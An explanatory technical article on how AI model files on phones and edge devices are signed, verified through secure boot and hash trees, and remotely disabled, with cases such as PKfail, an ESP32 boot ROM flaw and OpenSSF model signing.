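# Signature verification and remote disabling for AI models on mobile and edge devices

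## Models on devices: what is checked and what can be switched off

Signature verification lets a device confirm that software came from the expected maker and that nobody has changed it since. Remote disabling lets a maker or operator stop a feature, a model, an application or a whole device from a distance. Phone makers relied on both for operating systems and stolen handsets well before language models existed. They matter for AI now because many models run outside data centers on edge devices, which are phones, cameras, vehicles, robots and other machines that process data where it is produced. A company can directly replace a faulty model on its own servers, but to replace the same model on a hundred million phones, it depends on code inside each phone and on a connection that the phone's owner can switch off.

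### The layers of a phone

Google's Pixel 11, introduced in August (Boone and Rathi, 2026, *The Pixel 11 series*), has a Google chip that runs Gemini Nano, the company's language model for mobile devices. The phone's software has five layers.

| Layer | What it does | Supplier on a Pixel 11 | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Starts the chip and loads the operating system | Google | The first stage never changes after manufacture; later stages change with system updates |
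| Operating system | Controls the hardware and keeps apps apart | Google | Full Android updates |
| Model runtime (AICore) | Loads the model and handles requests to it | Google | System updates and separate app updates |
| Model files | Hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Google | Background downloads |
| Application | Sends requests and shows the answers | Any developer | App updates |

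The boot code belongs to the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Google's developer guide *Gemini Nano* describes one runtime, AICore. Apps send requests to AICore instead of opening the model files themselves. AICore screens the input, runs the model, screens the output and returns the result. The model consists of its main weights and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that each adjust it to one task. AICore has no direct internet access, so a separate open-source program downloads the models for it. Google also isolates AICore from most other software on the phone and changes the short list of exceptions only in a full Android update.

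AICore itself changes more often than that. *Google Pixel* (jetstream.blog, 2026) reports that it had two releases within five days in February, and that no public account of the second one's contents could be found. A Pixel can therefore have boot code installed at the factory, an operating system from last month and a model downloaded overnight.

On other phones, more companies share the work. Samsung builds its own foldables and adapts Android for them, while Google provides Gemini Nano. The accelerators, the parts of the chip that run the model fast, come from Google, MediaTek or Qualcomm, according to Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*. Apple supplies every layer of an iPhone except other companies' apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) traces three routes by which Apple's models reach the device. Some ship inside the signed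 system volume, the read-only part of storage that holds the operating system, and change only when the system does. Apple delivers others as trial variants, independently of the system. The rest download on demand and are stored outside the system volume.

App developers can also supply their own models. Apple offers the Core AI framework for this, and Google (2026) offers the LiteRT-LM runtime. The developer, not the phone maker, then chooses the model file.

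### On-device models in 2026

Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google's *Gemma 4 the new standard for local agentic intelligence on Android*. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists phones, tablets and laptops from 18 brands, divided among three versions of the model. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, launched on seven phones. *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) identified them as four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. The features built on these models are spreading faster than the newest version. Google extended its Gemini Intelligence features to the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 on November 10, as announced in *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026).

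Apple released its third generation of models with iOS 27 in September. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the previous generation's single on-device language model, which had about 3 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The new generation has two on-device models, which Apple built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the full model stays in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. For each request, a small part of the model selects suitable groups of weights, and the phone loads them alongside a core that is always active. The model uses between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time.

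The larger model needs 12 GB of memory, which excludes the basic iPhone 17 with its 8 GB (TechRepublic, *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing*, 2026). Apple (2026) offers Apple Intelligence, the set of features that these models support, much more widely, on the iPhone 15 Pro, every iPhone 16 or later, and iPads and Macs back to the M1 chip. Apple says it takes up to 14 GB of storage on the newest iPhones.

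Larger models take more work to verify. A phone that checked every byte of AFM 3 Core Advanced before each request would have to read all 20 billion parameters, though the request would use at most 4 billion. Makers of large on-device models therefore have to decide when to check a file and how much of it to check.

Language models are also a small minority of the models on a phone. Agyemang and colleagues counted 320 model files in 54 groups on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Of these, 32 were for voice services, 27 for search ranking, 22 for power management and six for sorting text messages. Because the phone was virtual and ran last year's system, the count on a new iPhone will differ somewhat, but it will still be in the hundreds.

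### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes too. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Agyemang and colleagues compared hashes and found that 22 model files in iPadOS were exact copies of files in iOS.

A hash alone gives no protection against someone who can replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature protects against this. The signer calculates the file's hash and processes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change to the file. If someone alters one weight of a signed model on its way to a phone, the phone calculates a different hash and the signature check fails.

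The phone must also check whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to its holder, usually with a list of permitted uses and an end date. A phone maker might certify that a key belongs to its model team, that it may be used to sign model files but not operating systems, and that it expires at the end of 2027.

Someone must sign the certificate too, and that signer needs a certificate in turn. The chain ends at the root of trust, the key or code in hardware that a device trusts without checking. All other checks start from it. For example, a manufacturer can burn the hash of its public key into the chip at the factory so that no later software can rewrite it.

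A nonce is a random number used once to prove that an answer is new. Suppose a server checks which software a phone is running. It sends the number 48213, and the phone signs its answer together with that number. If an attacker replays an answer recorded yesterday, the server rejects it because the signature covers a different number.

An over-the-air update replaces software through a network connection. The device downloads a package, checks its signature and installs the contents. Models change this way too. In May 2026 Android Authority found the Pixel 9 still on the second version of Gemini Nano and doubted that it would get a newer one soon. Google now lists the Pixel 9 under the third version, so its owners have a different model on the same hardware.

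### Authentic, current, stoppable

Any model file on a device raises three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether the file is authentic, meaning that the expected party signed it and it has not changed since. The second is whether it is current, meaning that the signer still wants devices to run that version. The third is whether it can be stopped.

A valid signature shows that a model is authentic, but not that it is current. Google's *About Android AICore* says that when an Android phone receives a new model, it keeps the old one for up to three days so that it can switch back at once if the new one fails. Both files are genuine, so a phone that checked only signatures would accept either. If Google had withdrawn the old version because of a flaw, an attacker who could make the phone return to it would bring back the flaw without forging anything, because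 the old signature would still be valid. Replacing a version with an older, validly signed one that has known flaws is called a rollback.

The current version of a model for a given device may be older than the newest one. Google lists the Xiaomi 17 under the second version of Gemini Nano and the Pixel 11 under the fourth, and both phones may have the version Google intends for them. To tell whether its model is current, a device needs fresh information from the signer about its own type of hardware, because the highest version number in existence may be meant for other hardware.

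The result of an authenticity check can become outdated. Agyemang and colleagues explain that Apple's devices verify the seal on the system volume at startup, and that the system does not check individual data files again when it uses them. For a model in that volume, the startup check covers later use only as long as the volume stays read-only.

Whether anyone can stop a model is separate from whether it is authentic and current, as two closely related Google models show. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and Google distributes it under the permissive Apache license. Gemini Nano 4 is built on it. A developer who downloads the latest Gemma 4 from Google to a laptop has an authentic, current file, but Google has no way to withdraw that copy. On a Pixel 11, every request to Gemini Nano 4 goes through AICore, which Google already uses to refuse requests from apps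 that are not in the foreground or have used up their quota. AICore also manages the model files, which gives Google a route for replacing them.

Even on the Pixel, remote disabling is possible but limited. Gemini Nano works in airplane mode, which Google presents as an advantage, but a phone in airplane mode can't receive a command from Google. Disabling the model may also leave the feature working, because Google lets developers build apps that send requests to its larger cloud models whenever Gemini Nano is unavailable. A user might notice little more than a delay.

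Owners of Apple devices can remove the on-device models from storage by turning off Apple Intelligence in the settings, according to UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). The university last verified these instructions in August, shortly before iOS 27. An operator who wants to stop a model on someone else's phone needs a remote disable function, often called a kill switch. These functions range from turning off one feature to locking the whole device.

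### Who wants a check to fail

How good a check is depends on whom it has to keep out, and the candidates differ mostly in what they can touch.

A remote attacker has no physical access to the device. The weakest can only send content for a model to process, such as a text message or a photo. An attacker who controls part of the network can also hold back updates, replay old messages, or hide from the device that a newer version exists (a freeze attack), all without the signer's private key. A malicious app runs on the phone itself. Agyemang and colleagues assume that such an app can call public functions and feed inputs to models but cannot write to the system volume.

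A thief has the hardware and plenty of time, though usually not the passcode. The thief often wants to keep the phone from being locked or erased remotely. The easiest way is to keep it offline so that it can't receive commands, which takes no technical skill. A thief with better equipment can open the case and work on the chips.

The owner has both the hardware and the passcode, and can install software, refuse updates or try to remove the maker's restrictions. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success in removing them. Someone with full administrator rights on an otherwise normal iPhone can read every model file and change anything outside the sealed volume. Someone who also controls the startup process can suspend the seal and alter the system's own models. "Adversary" is a technical term for the owner and doesn't imply bad motives. An owner may want to copy a company's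 model or escape a safety limit, but may equally want to keep a product working after its maker has stopped supporting it.

A company that supplies a chip, a software library, a training set or a finished model can introduce a flaw, by accident or on purpose, before the phone maker signs the result. The signature will still be valid, so the phone will install the flaw. Each company that contributes to a phone adds another place where this can happen.

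An insider works for the signer or the operator and may have access to the signing keys, the update servers or the disable function. Agyemang and colleagues exclude insiders and tampered deliveries from their analysis and assume that whatever Apple signs is authentic. That is reasonable for a study of what happens on the phone, but a company that runs an update service cannot exclude insiders, because anyone who can use its signing key can produce files that pass every signature check on every device. The disable function creates a similar risk. Unless the company limits each employee's authority, someone who is entitled to disable one stolen phone may be able to disable every phone.

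## How a device verifies its firmware before running it

An attacker who can replace the code that checks signatures doesn't need to forge a signature. A phone therefore checks its software in sequence every time it starts, beginning with code that nobody can change. Each stage verifies the next before running it. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust, and they call the procedure secure boot, or Verified Boot on Android.

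### From fixed code to the operating system

When a device powers on, its processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker built into the silicon. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes such code as an unchangeable part of the startup software that verifies the next component before transferring control to it. On most Android phones, the root of trust is a key that the manufacturer burned into the device, according to the Android Open Source Project's guide *Implement dm-verity*. The boot ROM uses this key to check the signature on the first bootloader, the program that loads the next stage. Each bootloader checks the next, and the last one checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.

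A phone's response to a failed check depends on how much of the phone is already working. The boot ROM can't display an error or switch to another operating system. If the bootloader fails its check, the boot ROM doesn't run it, and the device usually stays dark or waits for a repair through a cable. Many Android phones keep two copies of the operating system in separate areas of storage, called slots, so that an update can go into one while the phone runs from the other. If the copy in one slot fails its check, the last bootloader tries the other. If both fail, the phone can't start Android until someone repairs it.

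### One signature for many partitions

Android Verified Boot (AVB) covers the chain from the last bootloader upward. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* explains its central part, VBMeta, a small data structure that the manufacturer signs. A phone's storage is divided into partitions for the kernel, the rest of the system, the chip supplier's software and so on, and VBMeta holds a descriptor for each partition that records what it should contain. The bootloader checks VBMeta's signature with its copy of the manufacturer's public key. If the signature is valid, the bootloader can trust every hash in VBMeta.

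In this way, one signature can protect several gigabytes. If someone changes a byte of the system partition, the partition no longer matches the hash in VBMeta. If they also change the hash, the signature check on VBMeta fails. VBMeta also contains a rollback index, a number that lets the phone refuse older versions. A server can use a hash of the VBMeta data as evidence of what a phone is running.

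For a small partition, the descriptor contains an ordinary hash. In the documentation's example, the boot partition is 10.5 MB, which the bootloader can read into memory and hash in full. The system partition is a little over 1 GB. Hashing all of it at every start would delay the phone and drain its battery, so the descriptor contains the top value of a hash tree instead.

A descriptor can also delegate the signing of a partition to another organization. This chained partition descriptor contains only the partition's name and the other organization's public key, with no hash. The partition then has its own VBMeta structure, which that organization signs with its private key. A phone maker might delegate one partition to Google and another to a chip supplier. Each can then issue updates for its own partition without asking the phone maker to sign VBMeta again. Each delegation adds a private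 key that someone has to protect, though a thief who stole the supplier's key could sign only the supplier's partition. The phone maker can end the arrangement by issuing a new VBMeta that names a different key.

### How a hash tree checks one block

Suppose a partition has only four blocks of data, B1 to B4. When the manufacturer builds the software, it hashes each block to get H1 to H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get P, H3 and H4 together to get Q, and P and Q together to get the root hash, R.

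```
            R
         /     \
       P         Q
     /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4
    |    |    |    |
    B1   B2   B3   B4
```

The phone stores the whole tree, and the signed VBMeta contains R. When an app needs B3, the kernel hashes B3 and combines the result with the stored H4 to calculate Q. It then combines Q with the stored P to calculate R, and compares this with the signed value. It doesn't read B1, B2 or B4. An attacker who alters B3 can also alter the stored H3 to match, but that changes Q and therefore R, which no longer matches the signed value.

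Real hash trees are much wider. *dm-verity*, the Linux kernel's documentation of the component that does this work on Android, gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes each, or 128 MB. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one block, and the hashes of all the data fill 256 blocks. The hashes of those 256 blocks fill two more, and one last block holds the hashes of those two. To check a single data block from scratch, the kernel hashes that block and one block from each of the three levels above it, which is 16 KB instead of 128 MB. The whole tree takes up 259 blocks, about 1 MB.

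The saving is greater for larger partitions. Three levels of hashes are enough for 128 × 128 × 128 data blocks, or 8 GB, so the 1 GB system partition above needs no more hashing per block than the 128 MB example. Reading from storage takes so much longer than hashing that users hardly notice the added delay. For devices with very little memory or processing power, Linux has an option to check each data block only the first time it is read. This still detects changes made while the device was off, but not changes made while it is running.

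A mismatch can come from worn-out storage as well as from an attack. Since version 7.0, Android has kept extra data from which it can rebuild a damaged block, and the kernel verifies the rebuilt block against the same tree. If that fails too, the phone restarts. A permanently bad block could make the phone restart endlessly, so the bootloader switches to a different mode after the first restart. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that in this mode the kernel returns a read error to the app that requested the block, and the app has to handle the error or stop. The phone stays in this mode until it receives a new system, but the user can usually still copy data off it.

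These hash trees work only for partitions that the phone never writes to, because any legitimate change would alter the root hash. Gemini Nano's downloaded files therefore need a separate check. Verified Boot also can't prevent an attacker from exploiting a bug in correctly signed software while the phone is running, but it makes it hard for the attacker to keep access, because the phone detects any change to a verified partition when it next reads the changed data.

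### Locked and unlocked phones

The process described so far is for a locked phone, which won't start if a check fails. On an unlocked phone, the bootloader starts an operating system no matter who signed it. Switching between the two states requires a command from a connected computer and confirmation on the phone's buttons, which prevents remote attackers and malicious apps from making the switch.

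Locking or unlocking a phone also erases the user's data. A thief who unlocks a phone to install an altered system therefore loses access to the photos and messages on it. Erasing the data on locking protects buyers of used phones. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, someone who buys a developer's old phone and locks it should be able to trust that it runs the manufacturer's software, as long as no warning appears.

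The bootloader's warnings follow a color scheme, which the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* sets out.

| Screen | Cause | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Locked phone, manufacturer's key, no errors | The phone starts |
| Yellow | Locked phone running a system signed with the owner's key | The phone starts after ten seconds |
| Orange | Unlocked phone | The phone starts after ten seconds |
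| Red, "corrupt" | The kernel has found a bad block | The phone starts if the user presses a button, and otherwise turns off after 30 seconds |
| Red, no valid system | No copy of the operating system has passed | The phone can't start |

An owner may have good reasons to unlock the bootloader. Developers need to test systems that nobody has signed yet, and people with older phones may want a newer version of Android than the manufacturer still provides. Unlocking is ordinarily lawful, because the phone is the owner's property and the manufacturer supplied the unlocking command. Some manufacturers supply no such command, and whether an owner may then break the lock by other means depends on the country.

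As a compromise, Google's Pixel phones let the owner install their own public key while the phone is unlocked and then lock it again. The phone will then start systems signed by either Google or the owner, and all other checks still apply. Android's rules reserve this option for the end user, so a factory or shop must not install such a key before the sale.

Unlocking also limits what a manufacturer can disable remotely. If the code that carries out a disable command is part of Android, the owner of an unlocked phone can install a system that doesn't contain it.

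### Embedded boards

The maker of a camera or a door controller can build the same chain on a small circuit board, but has to assemble it from separate parts. Many such boards use the U-Boot bootloader, which supports AVB only if the manufacturer switches on several settings and adds the check to the startup commands. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* states that the integrity of U-Boot itself is out of scope. Unless the processor checks U-Boot first, an attacker can replace it with a version that skips the AVB check. The chain described in Digi's *Secure boot flow*, written for the company's own Android boards, accordingly begins with the processor's ROM.

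On the ESP32, a family of inexpensive chips for connected devices, secure boot is again the developer's choice. Eclypsium's *The Explosion of Hardware Hacking Devices* warns that the choice is permanent, because the chip records the setting in fuses that can't be reset. A developer who loses the signing key could be left with products that accept no new firmware, which is a reason to leave the feature off. Better instructions might help. Baldrian and Hallett (2024) surveyed the documentation and code that nine manufacturers give to developers of connected devices, and concluded that developers need more support with secure boot and two other basic security features.

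Current figures on how many devices enable secure boot are scarce. In a 2024 survey by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organization, 19% of developers listed secure boot among their security measures and 32% listed over-the-air updates, so at least 13% listed updates but not secure boot. These percentages can't be read as shares of devices, because one developer may be responsible for many more devices than another.

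Tests of actual products are also discouraging, though the best available ones are small and a few years old. In early 2023, the security company NCC Group tested a cheap and an expensive model of each of four types of office device for its *Enterprise Connected Device Vulnerability Assessment* (2024). Only two of the eight devices, the expensive camera and the cheap meeting room panel, blocked the installation of untrusted software. Anyone left alone with the expensive panel for a few minutes could make it run unsigned code without visibly altering it. When NCC Group reported the problems, the manufacturer replied mostly that physical security was out of scope. The British government, which had paid for the tests, asked industry and the public in May 2025 what it should do about such devices.

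### Leaked and forgotten keys

A chain of trust also fails when its signing key leaks. The best-known case is PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024. It affected PCs and servers, where the Platform Key is the master key of secure boot. Anyone who has the private half of this key can change the list of software the machine accepts at startup.

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) traced the problem to an example Platform Key that AMI, a company that writes firmware for computer makers, included in the code it gave its customers. The key's certificate was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and customers were supposed to replace it. Many never did, so machines from competing brands shared the same master key. The private half of the key later appeared on GitHub in a file with a four-character password.

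Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports an untrusted key in more than 10% of the tens of thousands of firmware images the company had collected from the past decade, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. Binarly then opened a website where anyone could check an image. LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), the slides of a conference talk, reports that 791 of the 10,095 uploaded images had an untrusted key. That is also about 8%, although people who suspect a problem are more likely to upload. The uploads showed that the problem went beyond office computers. TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive than initially* lists medical devices, voting machines, cash machines and payment terminals among the affected products, and mentions four more untrusted keys that Binarly had missed.

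Owners who heard about the problem could fix it fairly easily. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advised owners to install new firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test key. The tool can do this because a PC keeps its Platform Key in rewritable memory.

Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. Several manufacturers' Boot Guard keys have leaked, with a peak around 2023. Fusing the hash protects it from attackers, but it also means the manufacturer can't easily change the hash in machines it has already sold. As a result, Binarly (2025) still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025.

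Android manufacturers can make the same mistake as AMI's customers. Android's build tools sign VBMeta with a test key unless the manufacturer specifies another, and the private half of that test key is in the public source code. If the manufacturer forgets to replace it and builds the matching public key into the bootloader, anyone can sign an operating system that the phone will accept. *On Almost Signing Android Builds* (Visinescu, 2024) reports that NCC Group's consultants sometimes find Android builds signed with publicly known keys, even on devices with secure boot enabled. Visinescu published a script that manufacturers can use to look for such builds.

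### Flaws in fixed code and physical attacks

Because a boot ROM can't be changed, attackers can't tamper with it, but the manufacturer can't fix its flaws either. Espressif, which makes the ESP32, announced such a flaw in four of its chips in *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue in ESP32-H2 / ESP32-C5* (June 2026). ECDSA is a common signature method based on elliptic curves. A valid ECDSA signature consists of two numbers within a fixed range. The boot ROM in these chips doesn't properly check that range, so it may accept an invalid signature and run an attacker's firmware with full privileges.

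No software fix exists for the chips already sold. Espressif plans to correct the hardware in later versions, and until then recommends RSA, an older signature method, for new products. Devices already in use can sometimes switch to RSA if the manufacturer left a spare key slot. One of the four chips, the ESP32-C61, cannot use RSA because its secure boot supports only ECDSA.

The flaw is of limited use to a remote attacker because exploiting it requires rewriting the device's storage, which takes physical access or a place in the supply chain. Over-the-air updates go through different code that does check the range. A camera in a locked server room is therefore at little risk, but one on an outside wall, or one that a customer has returned to the shop, is more exposed.

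Someone with physical access to the device can also attack a boot ROM that has no flaw. In a fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply or clock so that the processor makes an error or skips an instruction. If this happens during a signature check, the chip may run software that it should have rejected. Such attacks need equipment and patience, and they compromise one device at a time. Chip makers defend against these attacks with sensors that detect the disturbance and code that repeats important checks.

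### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private RSA or elliptic-curve key from the public key, which every phone contains. No such computer exists yet, but a car or an industrial controller sold this year may still be in use when one does. Hash functions such as SHA-256 would be much less vulnerable, so the hash trees can stay as they are, but the signatures above them have to change.

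Google announced the first phase of this change for Android in March 2026, after moving its deadline for post-quantum cryptography forward to 2029, according to Privacy Guides' *Android 17 is Getting a Post Quantum Cryptography Upgrade* (2026). Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* says that AVB is adopting ML-DSA, a signature method approved by the US standards institute NIST that quantum computers are not expected to break. The smaller of the two ML-DSA versions that Android supports, ML-DSA-65, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 512 bytes for AVB's default RSA signatures.

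AVB's signing tool can now produce VBMeta structures with either size of ML-DSA signature. The code that checks these signatures on the phone works only if the manufacturer builds it with BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library. The default version returns an error, which stops the system from starting on a locked phone. A manufacturer therefore has to add ML-DSA support to the bootloader before it signs anything with ML-DSA.

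Android treats apps more cautiously than VBMeta. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2*, the new signing scheme for apps requires both a classical and a post-quantum signature, so an app remains protected if one method turns out to be weak. AVB's tool uses only one method for each VBMeta structure.

The earlier boot stages need new signatures too. If a chip still checks its first bootloader with an RSA key, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge a signature for a malicious bootloader that skips the ML-DSA check. Manufacturers can add ML-DSA to the bootloader with an update, but a boot ROM that supports only RSA will keep accepting RSA signatures for the life of the device.

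## How model files are signed and checked

Verified Boot can't cover a model that a phone downloads overnight. A camera or robot has the same gap if its maker updates the model monthly and the firmware yearly. The maker has to sign the model separately, and the device has to check that signature using code and a public key that secure boot has already verified. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the key along with the model.

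### Why ordinary file signing falls short

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives model sizes from less than 1 GB for compressed models to more than 1 TB for the largest. On an ordinary processor, hashing time grows in proportion to size. A phone that hashes 1 GB per second needs four seconds for a 4 GB model, which is acceptable after a long download but not before each answer.

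A model consists of several files. A language model's weights are useless without its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. Most language models also have a chat template, which arranges the user's message in the format the model learned in training. Publishers often split the weights across several files too. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends weight files of around 20 GB each.

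A publisher could sign each of these files separately. A device would then accept any combination of signed files, including new weights with last year's tokenizer. Both files are genuine, but if the tokenizer numbers its words differently, the model will produce nonsense. The publisher could instead pack all the files into one archive and sign it. Red Hat points out that a device then has to download and check the whole archive even if it needs only part of it, and that a small correction to the configuration file requires a new archive. This is impractical for a camera with little memory and a slow connection.

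A developer may also download a model from a public hub, adapt it and install it in a product that a third company sells. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that the original producer's signature prevents a compromised hub from altering the model unnoticed. The device checks the producer's signature, so it doesn't matter which server supplied the file.

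### The layers of an OpenSSF signature

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed a common way to sign models within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the software's signature format as a standard that other software can also use.

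An OMS signature is a separate file, usually called `model.sig`, that the publisher stores next to the model. CoSAI prefers this to embedding the signature in the model, which would require changing every existing model format. The file has several layers.

```
Sigstore bundle
|-- Verification material (public key or certificates)
`-- Envelope
    |-- Signature
    `-- Statement
        |-- config.json       hash
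        |-- tokenizer.json    hash
        `-- weights.bin       hash
```

The signing tool starts with the innermost layer, hashing every file in the model's folder and listing each file's path with its hash. Because the list includes paths, the check fails if someone renames a file or swaps the contents of two files, even though no data has changed. The tool can hash portions of very large files separately, so a computer with several processor cores can work on many portions at once.

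The tool then writes the list as a statement in in-toto, a standard format for signed claims about software. A label identifies the statement as a model signature, so that a program can't mistake it for another kind of claim. The statement has space for more information, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the signing software, mentions plans to include the model card, the publisher's written description of the model.

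Next, the tool signs the statement and stores it with its signature in one file, using a format called Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). CoSAI considered more elaborate alternatives but found that they offered more than a model signature needs.

The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material for checking the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. *Sentry* (2025), a research system for authenticating models and datasets, uses the same arrangement of envelope and bundle.

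To check a model, a device first verifies the signature on the statement. It then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the signed list. A publisher who corrects the configuration file must sign a new list but can reuse the hashes of the unchanged weights. Devices need to download only the corrected file and the new signature.

The public key in the bundle doesn't show whom to trust, because an attacker could replace the whole bundle with one containing their own key. The person or device checking the model must therefore specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's software has default settings for signing but none for verification, since no default signer would make sense.

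### Keys, certificates and identities

OMS supports three main ways to sign.

| Method | How long the private key lasts | What the device must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | Until the signer replaces it | The signer's public key |
| Certificate | Usually months or years | The certificate of the authority that vouches for the signer |
| Sigstore identity | Minutes | The signer's account, the login provider and Sigstore's own public keys |

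A plain key pair suits a company that signs its own models for its own cameras, because the company can build the public key into the firmware. But the key does not expire, so anyone who steals the private key can sign models for those cameras until the company has replaced the public key in every camera.

A certificate expires, and a device that trusts the issuing authority doesn't need a firmware update to accept a new signing key that the authority has certified. The signer still has to protect a private key for a long time. To make the key harder to steal, the signing software supports hardware devices that use it internally and don't release it.

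Sigstore, an open-source project first built for signing ordinary software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The signing tool generates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the signer's account. The tool signs the model and discards the private key. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log from which nobody can delete entries.

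Devices will check the model long after those ten minutes, so the bundle contains evidence from the log that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default and presents the log as a defense against insiders, since a rogue employee can't sign a model in the company's name without leaving a public record. The log doesn't prevent the signing, though, so it helps only if the company watches for entries it didn't make.

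On December 3, 2026, *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, disclosed that Sigstore had accepted a type of invalid public key. Combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, this flaw let an attacker who stole a single login token produce valid signatures indefinitely, beyond the ten-minute limit. Chainguard had reported the problem on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers corrected their Go, Rust and Python libraries the same day. The model signing software is built on the Python library, so anyone who checks Sigstore signatures with an older copy should update it.

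For most edge devices, a key pair or certificate is the simpler choice. The same company usually makes the device and signs the model, so it gains little from Sigstore, which links the signature to a public login account. Sigstore is more useful on a public hub, where a developer may want to check models from hundreds of publishers and can't collect a key from each.

### Changed, added and missing files

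Suppose a security camera has a model with three files. `weights.bin` holds the weights, `config.json` holds the settings, and `labels.txt` maps the model's numerical outputs to words such as "person" and "dog". The camera's maker has signed a list of the files and their hashes. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Signed hash |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | 41c0 |
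| `labels.txt` | 9be7 |
| `weights.bin` | d25a |

If an attacker changes one byte of `weights.bin`, the camera calculates a completely different hash, perhaps 07f3, and rejects the model. If the attacker adds a fourth file, `extra.bin`, the camera finds a file that isn't on the list. If `labels.txt` is missing, the list has an entry without a file. Red Hat engineers demonstrated this last case by deleting the configuration file of a small IBM model. The tool reported a mismatch and the check failed.

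In all three cases the signature on the list is still valid because the list hasn't changed. The check fails when the camera compares the list with the files. If the attacker also replaces d25a with 07f3 on the list, the files match the list, but the signature is no longer valid. If the attacker then signs the altered list with another key, the camera rejects it because the new signature doesn't verify against the public key in its firmware.

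Of these cases, users can relax the rule only for added files. Sigstore's version history, *Releases*, lists an option introduced in version 1.1.0 that ignores files that are not on the signed list. This is convenient when a download tool leaves its own files in the folder, but dangerous if the program that runs the model loads every file there, because it would also load any file an attacker had added.

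The version history also records a serious mistake in version 1.0, which the developers corrected in version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the command-line tool could still report success and return the success code. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. Tests that used only intact models could not have revealed the mistake, so a device maker should also test its own check with altered, added and missing files.

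Some files are better left off the signed list. A publisher may want to add a security scan or an audit months after releasing a model, and might collect these documents in one growing file. If the list included that file, each new document would break the model's signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the software's developers, ralphbean therefore recommends giving later documents their own signatures. However, someone could then delete an unfavorable audit without affecting the model's signature, so a user who depends on the audit has to set a separate rule that rejects the model if the audit is missing.

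### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company uses the certificate method and signs each version just before publication. In its example, a developer downloads DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras, with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and checks them with the open-source tool.

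IBM signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity, an IBM email address that it publishes in its instructions. IBM still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google tried on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. The site automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity during the upload. This requires no effort from the uploader, but the signature doesn't show what happened to the model before the upload. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication.

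The coalition divides signing practice into three levels of maturity.

| Level | What the signatures cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files and who signed them | A camera accepts only models signed by its maker |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Links between a model and what it was built from | The signature on an adapted model refers to the original model's signature |
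| 3. Attestations and policy | Claims about training, tests and compliance that software can evaluate | A hospital's server refuses models without a signed test result |

NVIDIA's and IBM's published instructions check files and signers, which is level 1. CoSAI lists edge deployment among the areas that still need research.

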